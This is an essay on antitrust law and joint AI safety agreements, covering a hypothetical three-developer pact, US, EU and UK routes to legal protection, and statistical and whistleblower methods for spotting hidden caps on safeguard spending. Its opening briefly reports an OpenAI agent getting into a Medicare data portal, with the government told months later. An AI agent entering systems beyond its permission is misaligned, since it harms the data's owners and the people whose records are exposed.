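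The proposal followed an incident about which the government was told too little, and too late. An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare data portal in June 2026, but the government heard of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company might reasonably delay a public announcement while others fix the same flaw, but that doesn't justify waiting three months to tell the affected government. A government review suggested criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules. It also recommended exploring limits on how officials may use what companies report, which Piper Alderman compares to existing protections meant to encourage early and open reporting. These recommendations are compatible if the protection covers prompt reports but not the harm itself. The government published the review's 18 recommendations but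 not the full report, apparently for national security reasons. A safety agreement could handle a sensitive audit the same way.

### The invented agreement, clause by clause

Suppose A, B and C had kept all six clauses of their original agreement. They can publish the common test, the threshold and the minimum safeguards (clauses 1 to 3) almost in full. The published test method should cover how long a model has to break in, what counts as human help and when the tester allows a rerun, while the tester keeps the tasks themselves. The threshold can appear exactly as the firms wrote it. For the safeguards, the firms can publish the result they require and withhold the details of how their filters recognise hacking requests. A notice in the published version could read:

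> We have withheld the part of clause 3 that describes how filters recognise hacking requests, because publishing it would help people get past the filters. The tester has read the full text and confirms that it sets no upper limit on any firm's safeguards.

The firms should get legal advice on the 60-day wait (clause 4) before they agree to it, and preferably before they exchange drafts. If the lawyers approve a shorter wait that lasts only as long as testing requires, the firms should publish it and explain its length, so that readers can challenge the number of days.

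The firms should delete the limit on spending for safeguards (clause 5). If they publish it, they announce that they have agreed to cap safety spending. If they publish only the minimum safeguards and keep the limit private, customers will wrongly believe that the firms are free to compete on safety. The firms must also stop following the limit, because an agreement can continue after its text is deleted. They should keep the earlier draft, since a court may want to see it and would draw inferences from its absence.

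The firms should also drop advance notice of release dates (clause 6), and they should not replace it with a public calendar. Each firm can give its dates only to the tester, under a contract that forbids the tester from sharing them.

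## Ways to get legal protection, and the disclosure each requires

After dropping the riskier clauses, firms A, B and C still have a common test, a threshold, minimum safeguards and perhaps a three-week wait while the tester works. A court would probably accept all of these, but the firms may want more certainty because a plaintiff can demand treble damages. They could seek official approval first. However, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, private plaintiffs and foreign authorities can all bring cases, and an approval that binds one of them often doesn't bind the others.

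Encouragement from officials doesn't count as approval. In the *Socony-Vacuum* case of 1940, the oil companies argued that federal employees had known about and gone along with their gasoline purchases. The Supreme Court said that employees who "winked at" the purchases could not give the companies immunity, because Congress had set a procedure for getting it, which the companies hadn't followed. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't protect its signatories either, because no statute lets a president set aside the Sherman Act by endorsing a voluntary promise.

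### Guidance from the US agencies

The weakest protection is general guidance, in which the Justice Department and the FTC explain how they would assess a type of agreement. A firm can rely on it without disclosing anything. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their discretion. Courts may find it persuasive in private and state cases, as Mondaq notes, but they don't have to follow it.

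The agencies' main guidelines on cooperation between competitors dated from 2000. They set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge an agreement. One covered competitors with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. The other covered joint research if at least three independent rivals had the means to do similar work. Neither applied to agreements that were illegal per se. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, partly because they did not address technologies such as AI, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

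In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines. They were still working on the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. As of early December, the agencies do not appear to have issued a replacement or any guidance on AI safety.

Bringing back the old safety zones would do little for A, B and C, because their combined share is probably above 20 per cent. A useful safe harbour (a set of conditions under which an agency promises not to challenge an agreement) would have to depend on what the firms agree to do, whatever their size. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for one covering AI safety and security, with limits that Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, had proposed. Abbott would exclude naked agreements on prices or output, restraints unrelated to the joint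 work, unnecessary exchanges of sensitive information, and rules that shut out competitors without a technical or investment-based reason. With these limits, the safe harbour would not cover the 60-day wait, the cap on safeguard spending or the notice of release dates. The firms would also have to give a technical reason for any rule that shut out firm D's open-weight models.

After the withdrawal, the agencies still have one relevant document in force, their 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, alluded to it in September 2026 when he said he was open to discussing AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objects that the statement deals with technical data such as attackers' internet addresses and does not adequately cover jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) or corrupted training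 data. This gap looks easy to close, because a warning about a jailbreak is as technical as one about a computer virus. Extending the statement to discussions of how capable the next model is or when it will be ready would be much harder.

### An opinion on one agreement

To get a business review letter, firms describe a specific proposed arrangement to the Justice Department, which replies that it does or doesn't currently intend to challenge it. The department can still sue later, but according to its rules, it has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared, provided the firms told it everything. The FTC issues advisory opinions in a similar way. If the commissioners give the opinion, they promise not to act against a firm that relied on it in good faith and stops the conduct when they withdraw it. FTC staff can also give opinions, but without that promise.

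This route requires a good deal of disclosure. The Justice Department publishes the request along with its reply, and normally releases the supporting documents within 30 days, except for anything the firm shows good reason to keep confidential. A, B and C could ask it to withhold the details of their filters, but would have a poor case for withholding the threshold. If they left a secret cap on spending out of the request, the letter would not protect them.

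The department considers only proposed conduct, so the firms have to ask before they begin. An ordinary review can take months, and the developers may have released another model by then. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent health requests within seven days. Woodward has said that anyone from a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but a meeting offers much less protection than a letter.

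A letter can also lose value when the government changes. In 2015 the Justice Department told the engineers' association IEEE that it would not challenge a new policy on patents. In 2020, under different leadership, it wrote again to say that people had wrongly taken the first letter as an endorsement and that parts of its analysis were out of date. The next leadership downgraded the second letter to a comment in 2021. IEEE had done nothing to cause either change.

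The letter does not prevent private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing. The National Law Review's *DOJ Antitrust Division Defers to State Attorneys General for Certain Local Merger* describes several recent merger cases in which states publicly disagreed with the federal agencies or sued on their own. States can enforce the rules on collusion just as independently.

### Notifying joint research or a standards body

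The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives some protection against private plaintiffs. Congress passed the first version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, in federal and state cases. If the firms also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, with interest and costs, instead of three times the loss. Firms can recover their legal fees if they defeat a frivolous claim.

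They have to disclose very little in return. The notification names the parties and describes the nature and objectives of the venture. The government then publishes a notice with the names and the general area of work, and keeps the rest confidential. If plaintiffs have a probability $p$ of winning and their loss is $L$, notification lowers the firms' expected damages by

$$3pL - pL = 2pL$$

If firms have a 5 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit and the loss is $120 million, the protection saves them an expected $12 million. Firms that have already announced their agreement give up almost nothing to get it.

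However, the act covers less than A, B and C need. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks well-drafted safety work could qualify, because the act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing and the exchange of research. The common hacking test fits this definition well. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output and most restrictions on how the parties market their own products. A promise not to release a model without certain safeguards could easily fall under one of these exclusions.

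In 2004 Congress extended the act to standards bodies that follow the open, balanced process described in the federal circular on private standards. To qualify for the lower damages, a body must notify the agencies within 90 days of starting its work and submit documents showing what the work covers. The government again publishes only a general notice.

The extension protects the standards body and its staff, but not the companies that take part. If it had been in force during the Hydrolevel affair, it could have reduced the damages against the engineering society, but McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages. This division seems sensible, since the company was the one with something to gain. A committee can therefore write the list of safeguards under some protection, but the firms' promise to one another to follow it has none. The firms could reduce their legal risk by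 each deciding separately whether to adopt the list.

### A voluntary agreement for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by giving companies a defence against both federal and state antitrust claims. The president, or an official acting for the president, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and can then invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement. The agreement takes effect only if the attorney general, after consulting the chair of the FTC, finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. It lasts up to five years, and the government can extend it with a new finding.

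The government announces the drafting meetings at least seven days ahead and opens them to the public unless the participants need to discuss classified information, trade secrets or similar matters. An official chairs the meetings, someone keeps a full transcript, and the attorney general must publish the finding. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic, and it published the whole agreement.

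The act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement to stop models from attacking power stations might qualify for the procedure. The 60-day wait is harder to fit, because governments have mostly used the section to get more of something, such as masks or tanker ships, whereas the wait would delay the supply of new models. The section's text does not clearly rule this out, but no court appears to have considered the question.

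The firms would have to prove that they kept to the agreement and followed the rules, and they would lose the defence if their purpose was to break antitrust law. They would also need the government to be willing to start the process, and they would have no protection abroad.

### Lobbying together

Competitors can jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a law that hurts their rivals. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to a misleading publicity campaign that railways had run to get laws against long-distance lorries. Companies lose this protection if the lobbying is a sham, for example if they file baseless objections only to delay a competitor.

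A, B and C may therefore draft a bill that makes every developer wait 60 days, and campaign for it together. The protection covers their request and any harm that follows if Congress grants it, but not a private agreement to wait 60 days while Congress considers the bill. It also doesn't cover lobbying within a private standards body, and steel conduit makers who did this were denied protection.

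Companies that lobby Congress have to file quarterly reports on how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but they do not have to publish their drafts. A firm could therefore help write the rules for its whole industry and disclose less than it would in a business review.

### Self-regulation under a government supervisor

The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises brokers' organisations such as FINRA, the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange show how much these organisations' legal protection depends on that supervision.

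In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to a Dallas dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court let him sue because the Securities and Exchange Commission had no power to review such decisions. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that members charged. This was plain price fixing, but the Court found the exchange immune because the Commission had the power to change the rates and had been reviewing them for years.

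State supervision can also protect companies from federal antitrust law, but only if the state actually exercises it. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, told shops to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused the board immunity because no state official outside the profession had supervised the decision. An AI authority run by developers would need a supervisor that read its decisions and could overrule them.

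*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator modeled on FINRA. The developers' own Authority would have no federal supervisor, but it might still qualify for lower damages as a standards body if it is open and balanced enough.

Supervised bodies do much of their work in public. The Commission publishes most of FINRA's proposed rules for comment before approving them, and FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions. Firm D could read a proposed safeguard and object to it before it took effect.

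### An exemption from Congress

Congress can exempt an activity from antitrust law and decide how far the exemption goes, whether it also overrides state law, and what the companies must disclose. Two existing exemptions have completely different disclosure requirements.

Shipping lines may coordinate their sailings and capacity on American routes if they file their agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission. The commission announces each filing and publishes the text. An agreement normally takes effect after 45 days, and private plaintiffs then can't bring an antitrust case over conduct it covers.

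The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about cyber threats and defences without violating antitrust law, and without filing or publishing anything. Information they share with the government is also exempt from freedom of information requests. The act does not permit price fixing, market division or exchanges about future competitive plans. Congress set it to expire in September 2025 and has since extended it temporarily, so a developer should check that it is still in force before relying on it.

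Felstead thinks some exchanges between AI developers may already fall under the 2015 act, but he would prefer an express exemption for the risks of frontier models. He also suggests amending the research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a risk. Companies could restrict output only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, and the process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. A wait after a failed test would fit these conditions, but a wait for every model would not.

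*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. The exemption apparently did not survive the negotiations that followed. Congress had still not finished the bill in late November, so the idea could return, but *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff) suggests that by then the argument over AI in the bill was mostly about chip exports.

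### A law that imposes the standard

If Congress required every frontier developer to pass a common test before release, A, B and C would not need to agree on it, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear, as Felstead notes. The text of a law is public, and so is most of the process of writing it.

But a law protects only the conduct it requires. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that it would require the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. None of these duties would make developers adopt the same threshold, so an agreement between A, B and C on 3 runs in 10 would have no more legal protection than before.

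A revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November comes closer to a shared standard. Kasanmascheff reports that it would set a federal minimum for safeguards, while states could generally enforce laws at least as protective. The June draft would have put a three-year block on certain state laws about developing AI models. A federal minimum would give the firms legal protection for the safeguards it lists. They would need to defend for themselves any joint promise to exceed it, and a joint promise never to exceed it would repeat the carmakers' mistake with AdBlue.

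### Protection in Europe and Britain

A US antitrust exemption does not protect a developer from EU competition law. In 1988, in an earlier stage of the *Wood Pulp* case, American exporters relied on a US statute that exempted their joint sales from antitrust law. The EU's Court of Justice rejected their argument because the statute allowed joint sales but did not require them. The Court did not decide whether a foreign law that required the conduct would have excused it. A developer that follows a mandatory American standard therefore has a better argument in Europe than one that only has an exemption, though that argument is untested.

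EU law also makes it easier to prove coordination. In March 2026, discussing pricing software, a senior Commission official said that the Commission does not need to prove a formal agreement. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), a concerted practice or an exchange of information is enough. A US government letter about the wording of a contract wouldn't cover what three safety teams told one another in conversation.

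Companies can ask the Commission for a guidance letter if their question is new and the answer would be useful to others. Under its 2022 notice, the Commission publishes the letter without confidential details. In principle, it will not fine a company for conduct that relied on the letter in good faith. The letter doesn't bind national courts or competition authorities. The Commission has used the procedure sparingly, but it issued two letters in July 2025, one to port operators who wanted to buy electric equipment together. An agreement on hacking tests looks at least as novel as the port operators' plan.

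The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has an "open door" policy that lets companies discuss proposed environmental agreements with it. If they disclose everything and the proposal raises no concerns, the authority doesn't expect to fine them. It publishes a summary of its view so that others can learn from the case. The policy covers matters such as climate change but not AI safety. Developers could still ask for informal advice, but the authority doesn't promise to answer, and a private plaintiff could still sue them.

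### The dispute over a waiver

In September, Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver and wrote that the US government should "mediate or at least enable these discussions" (quoted in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, 2026). Accounts of the waiver's scope differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes protection for cooperation on safety measures, while *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Regulators could not have granted that exemption, because even if an agency declines to sue, it can't stop customers from suing.

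David Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending" that they needed antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel. Ferguson doubted their sincerity in asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could honestly want both, because a law takes years and a waiver might cover the meantime. But Ferguson has a point that the same few companies would gain twice, from rules that are expensive for newcomers and from permission to compete less with one another.

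Lina Khan, who previously led the FTC, thinks existing laws can deal with dangerous or untested products. She seems to be answering a different question, because product laws may punish a developer for releasing a harmful model but don't determine whether three developers may agree on a test. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, addresses such agreements directly and says that legitimate collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Woodward also considers the existing framework sufficient.

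Altman thinks OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, and Kanter's view is similar for work on tests, evaluators and incident reports. Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao prefer structured talks to an exemption. Such talks could exclude discussion of release dates and prices, but they would give the companies no defence if a plaintiff still sued.

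For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American business, asked experts in November about competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. The experts mostly agreed with the officials. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, including business review letters. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought it dangerous to let the agencies weigh safety against harm to competition at all, because the engineers' case of 1978 may forbid it and because advocates of other social goals could ask for the same treatment.

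The survey was small and anonymous, and the Chamber gave no vote count. The survey's second option combined "exemption or guidance", so several respondents had to explain that they wanted only the guidance. Still, the written answers show fairly clearly that specialists of varied politics distrust an exemption drafted by Congress.

Considering each clause separately resolves much of the disagreement. Kanter and Woodward are persuasive about common tests and warnings, for which a letter or a paragraph of guidance would remove most of the remaining doubt about how the agencies would respond. Amodei is right that joint limits on the pace of development need more protection, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also says that the research act protects such agreements only partially. But only Congress can grant a strong exemption for those limits, and if it is willing to act, it could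 impose the limits itself, which would also bind the developers who don't want to slow down. An exemption would be better mainly if Congress could agree to permit a slowdown but not to require one, or if the technology changed too fast for a law to specify the details.

### Does stronger protection require more disclosure?

| Route | Protection in the United States | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
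| Agency guidance | The agencies will probably not sue | The guidance, but nothing about the firms |
| Business review letter or FTC opinion | The agency has stated its view of this agreement | The request, the reply and usually the evidence |
| Notification under the research act | Rule of reason, and actual damages only | The parties' names and the general subject |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | The official finding, and the meetings unless closed |
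| Lobbying | Near-complete, but only for the lobbying | Spending and the subjects of lobbying |
| Supervised self-regulation | Immunity for what the supervisor really controls | Proposed rules, comments and many decisions |
| Statutory exemption | As broad as Congress makes it | Every agreement in shipping, almost nothing in cybersecurity |
| Law imposing the standard | Near-complete for whatever the law requires | The law and any reports it demands |

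Stronger legal protection does not consistently require more disclosure. A section 708 agreement requires far more openness than guidance does. But notification under the research act requires much less disclosure than a business review letter, even though notification helps against private plaintiffs and the letter does not. The 2015 cybersecurity act gives a full exemption for secret exchanges.

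Disclosure seems to depend more on whether an official approves a particular agreement. When the government clears a deal between three firms, their competitors and customers have an interest in seeing it, and may know something the applicants left out. When Congress protects a whole category of conduct, such as warning a rival about a computer virus, it has already decided that the category is worth protecting. Secrecy is also useful in that case, because publishing a warning too early would help attackers. That reason is weak for a shared safety threshold, so an exemption for safety standards should follow the shipping example and require the firms to file the text publicly.

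None of the existing routes automatically requires the firms to publish their test results. A business review could reveal every clause of the agreement without showing whether anyone later complied. The government could ask for results as a condition, and a new law could demand them, but otherwise publication is voluntary.

Under current law, A, B and C would do best to have an open standards body write the test and the safeguards, and to make sure the body files its notification on time. They could then ask the Justice Department for a letter on their own promise to follow the standard, including the three-week wait for testing, before any of them signs. If they still want 60 days, they can lobby for it. Asking for a letter is risky because the department may refuse to clear the agreement. The firms would then have given the government and future plaintiffs a full description of a plan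 the department would not approve, so they should decide beforehand which clauses they would drop.

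## How an outsider can judge a published standard

Suppose firms A, B and C have published their standard, including the three-week wait for testing. Customers, journalists, rivals and regulators can read the text, and later they can see which models the firms release and how well those models resist misuse. Regulators can also demand documents, but everyone else has to rely mostly on what is public. Outsiders need to judge separately whether the standard makes models safer and whether it hides a restraint on competition, because a standard can do well on one and badly on the other.

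### Six checks

1. May each party exceed the standard?
2. Can someone else test whether a model meets it?
3. Who can join?
4. Do the parties date and explain exceptions and revisions?
5. Has an independent auditor looked for side agreements?
6. Does each party still decide its release dates alone?

An outsider can first check whether any party advertises that it exceeds the standard. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) recommends a market that rewards firms for going beyond the baseline, and a standard can help by defining a higher level that customers can ask for. If nobody advertises better safeguards, the parties may have agreed not to. In 2025 the European Commission fined 15 carmakers and their trade association for a cartel whose members had, among other things, agreed not to advertise how much of an old car could be recycled, according to Eurometal's *EU,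 UK fine carmakers for recycling cartel*. Morningstar's *UK CMA fines carmakers GBP78 million over green ad, recycling cartel* adds that all the manufacturers in the British case except Renault had also agreed not to disclose the percentage of recycled material in their cars.

A rule is testable if two people who apply it to the same model get the same answer. The strict version of the safeguards rule, under which a model must succeed in "fewer than 1 of 10" hacking runs after an expert attacks its protections, can be read in two ways. If it means no successes in ten runs, a model with a 20 per cent success rate has about an 11 per cent chance of passing, and one with a 5 per cent success rate has about a 40 per cent chance of failing. If it means a success rate below 10 per cent, the tester needs far more than ten runs. An outside researcher with permission to attack released models could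 run each one a hundred times. If three models in a row succeeded in about 20 of those 100 runs after passing a ten-run test, luck would be a poor explanation, because all three would pass only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

To judge whether membership is open, an outsider needs the admission criteria, the fee, and the reasons for any refusals. A non-member such as Firm D can test this by applying, then publish the reply for others to see. When the developers revise the standard, they should keep the old text available and give a reason specific enough to check, unlike "updated in the light of experience", which could justify any change.

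An auditor can't prove that no side agreement exists, so it should list what it examined. Useful items include meeting minutes, messages between the firms' safety teams, safeguard budgets before and after signing, and signed statements from executives that there is no other understanding. If an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a side agreement, and the audit would detect an existing one 60 per cent of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 9 per cent. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed might notice a cap on safeguard spending, but they wouldn't ordinarily read an executive's messages to a competitor.

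Mondaq advises companies that collaborate on safety to preserve independent decision-making, and outsiders can partly check whether they set release dates independently. If the tester publishes the date it received each model, anyone can count the days until release. With a three-week wait, many gaps of 21 to 25 days would be normal. But if all three firms kept releasing models after almost exactly 60 days, they might still be following the wait they had deleted.

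The White House accord of September 2026 is a useful example because it is short. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, the 308-word text calls for each signatory to monitor its models' capabilities, empower an internal verification team, accept an external auditor and have a board committee oversee all this. It uses "should" throughout and contains no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, so the deadlines that Reuters reported must have come separately. It sets no level of safety that a party could exceed and no threshold that anyone could test, and none of its four measures concerns release dates. An antitrust lawyer would find little to object to in it, but a customer couldn't use it to tell which signatories are careful.

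### What the firms spend on safeguards

The published text may allow firms to exceed the standard while a private understanding forbids it. Spending on safeguards can help to reveal this. Suppose firms A, B and C spent 4, 7 and 11 per cent of a model's budget on safeguards before the agreement, and meeting the published minimum costs 5 per cent. If the standard is only a floor, A would raise its spending to 5 per cent, while B and C would stay at 7 and 11. If it is only a ceiling, A would stay at 4 per cent, while B and C would cut their spending to 5. If it is both, all three would spend 5 per cent.

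| Per cent of budget | Before | Floor at 5 | Ceiling at 5 | Both at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Firm B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Firm C | 11 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 7.3 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5 |

An outsider can't detect a hidden ceiling from the spending of A, the least careful firm, because A's spending rises from 4 to 5 whether or not the floor is also a ceiling. The firms could truthfully announce that A has improved in either case. Spending by B and C is more informative. Both already exceeded the floor, so it gives them no reason to spend less, and a fall in their spending needs another explanation.

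Average spending can rise even when the most careful firm cuts its own. If the firms had started at 1, 2 and 6 per cent and all moved to 5, the average would have risen from 3 to 5 per cent. Outsiders therefore need to look at each firm separately.

They can also miss a ceiling that stops spending from rising but doesn't lower it. Suppose C spends 11 per cent and would have raised this to 14 as models became more dangerous, but has secretly agreed to stop at 11, so its figure doesn't change. The AdBlue carmakers' agreement was partly of this kind, since it covered cars they had not yet designed.

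Developers don't usually publish these figures, and publishing them promptly would help rivals enforce a ceiling. An auditor could collect them in confidence, warn a regulator if the most careful firms cut back sharply, and publish them two years later. By then they would do little to help police a cartel, but researchers could still compare them.

### Innocent reasons for a fall

The share of a model's cost that C spends on safeguards can fall even if C doesn't cut its spending. If C spends $110 million on safeguards for a $1 billion model and the same amount for a $2 billion model, the share drops from 11 to 5.5 per cent, so outsiders should also ask for the amount in dollars. Or C may have spent 11 per cent because one model had unusual problems, in which case its next figure would probably be lower even without the agreement. Figures for several models before the agreement would show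 whether 11 per cent was normal for C.

Safeguards may also have become cheaper. If C once paid experts to write thousands of example hacking requests and a model can now write them, C can get the same protection for half the money.

C may instead have imitated the published figure. Once everyone knows that 5 per cent is enough to comply, C's finance director may ask why the company spends more than twice that. C can then cut its spending without any understanding with A or B. This is probably lawful, but it leaves C's customers with weaker safeguards, which is another reason to define safeguards by their results rather than their cost.

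| Further evidence | If there is a secret ceiling | If methods are cheaper | If C imitated the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's safeguards under attack | Weaker, or no longer improving | As strong as before | Weaker |
| Developers that didn't sign | No similar fall | A similar fall | A fall among those that compare themselves with the standard |
| When the fall begins | Around the talks or the signing | When the new method arrives | After publication |
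| C's internal papers | Discuss what A and B have promised | Discuss the method | Compare C with the published figure |

Test results are the most useful of these for an outsider because they don't depend on C's explanation. If C's models resist attacks as well as they did before, the cut has done no obvious harm. If they resist attacks less well, cheaper methods probably don't explain the cut, and the comparison with other developers becomes important. Suppose a similar developer that didn't sign cut its share from 10 to 8 per cent over the same period. The same cause may explain 2 of the 6 points that C cut, but the other 4 still need explaining.

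A regulator that can read C's papers should ask whether the cut would have made business sense if B had stayed at 7 per cent. If C expected to lose cautious customers to B and cut anyway, it may have known that B would cut too.

### How well do statistical screens work?

Competition authorities have a similar problem with prices, and many of them use screens, which are statistical tests for signs of collusion in market data. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) divides these into structural and behavioural screens. Structural screens identify markets where collusion would be easy, for instance because there are few sellers and newcomers face high barriers. Frontier AI has both features, though its rapid innovation makes collusion harder. But a structural screen would give much the same result before and after A, B and C signed their agreement, so it can't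 show whether the agreement hides anything.

Behavioural screens look for conduct that is hard to explain by competition. The Swiss competition authority used two on bids for road-building contracts. One was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average, which tends to be low when firms collude. The other was the relative distance,

$$\frac{b_2-b_1}{\sigma_L}$$

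where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the lowest and second-lowest bids and $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the losing bids. Suppose four competing firms bid 100, 103, 107 and 112. The relative distance is about 0.7. If they have arranged for the first firm to win, the other three may bid 106, 107 and 108, close to one another but safely above the winner, and the relative distance is 6.

The two measures were inconclusive at first, possibly because some firms and contracts were outside the cartel. The authority then looked for groups of firms that kept appearing together in suspicious tenders, and for signs that they took turns to win. It opened an investigation in 2013 and by 2016 had fined eight firms a total of about 5 million Swiss francs. Wallimann, Imhof and Huber later improved on such methods in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020), but accuracy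 still fell as the number of honest bidders rose.

Other authorities have had mixed results, according to the OECD. In Brazil, two bidders for fire-protection contracts gave the same email address, and screening helped persuade a judge to allow raids on 14 companies. South Korea's system, launched in 2006, gave so many tenders high scores that officials had trouble choosing which to investigate. It had led to 16 cases by 2021, 13 of them in 2018 or later, after the authority had improved it. Britain withdrew its tool in 2020, about two years after launching it, partly because there was no central collection of tenders for the tool to learn from.

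Authorities rarely publish how often their screens are right. Researchers do, but their figures need care. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) reports that a combination of screens classified conduct correctly 89 per cent of the time in pooled data from two Italian cases. For an outsider the more useful number is precision, which *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a test of screens on railway contracts, defines as the share of flagged cases that really are cartels. If a share $\pi$ of markets contain a cartel, and the screen flags a share $r$ of the cartels and a share $f$ of the innocent markets, precision is

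$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose that 5 per cent of markets contain a cartel, and that the screen correctly classifies 89 per cent of markets with a cartel and 89 per cent of those without. Only about 30 per cent of the markets it flags would then contain a cartel. Arve, Garcia Pires and colleagues (2025), in *The value of screening tools in cartel cases*, recommend using several tests to reduce false alarms. If two such screens made independent errors and an authority acted only when both flagged a market, that share would rise to about 78 per cent. In practice, screens that use the same data often make the same mistakes.

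Screens would be much weaker for A, B and C. A road-building authority may have hundreds of similar tenders, but three developers might release a dozen major models a year, each different. If a firm's spending on safeguards were as likely to fall as to rise for unrelated reasons, B and C would both cut theirs a quarter of the time. Most machine-learning screens must also be trained on examples of proven collusion, and there appear to be none involving AI safeguards. Even with good data, screens can't distinguish an explicit agreement from tacit collusion, as OECD (2013) warned. A fall in C's spending is therefore a good reason to ask C for an explanation, but not nearly enough evidence to accuse it of collusion.

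### Leniency and whistleblowers

Better evidence of a side agreement usually comes from someone who knows about it. Under a leniency programme, the first cartel member to confess can escape punishment. The OECD considers such programmes the most important way of detecting cartels, although applications fell by 64 per cent worldwide between 2015 and 2020.

Mercedes-Benz exposed the carmakers' silence about recycling by applying for leniency in September 2019, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Under its old name, Daimler, the company had also revealed the AdBlue cartel. NDTV's *EU Fines 15 Major Carmakers $495 Million Over Vehicle Recycling Cartel* reports that Mercedes-Benz escaped a fine of €35 million, while the others had to pay about €458 million in total. The cartel had lasted about 15 years, so the lack of a confession in a standard's first year or two is only weak evidence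 that there is no side agreement.

An AI developer that confessed to a ceiling on safeguards would be less sure of leniency in the United States, because the Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* covers price fixing, bid rigging and market allocation, and such a ceiling doesn't clearly belong to any of these. A developer that did qualify would also be protected in private lawsuits. Daily Journal's *US DOJ gives important new guidance for antitrust leniency* explains that a firm granted leniency pays only for the harm from its own sales, and that these damages aren't trebled. If three firms with equal sales caused a loss of $120 million, the one that confessed would owe $40 million, while either of the others could have to pay most of the trebled $360 million.

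Employees can also report a cartel, and since 2025 the Justice Department has offered them rewards. In January 2026 it paid the first, $1 million, to someone whose information led to a $3.28 million fine for rigging online auctions of used cars, according to the department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. Rewards range from 15 to 30 per cent of the money collected, and the department warned companies that their own employees might now report to it before they do. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) says one official spoke of a "frenzy" of reports in the programme's first months, though a large number of reports doesn't necessarily mean many good ones.

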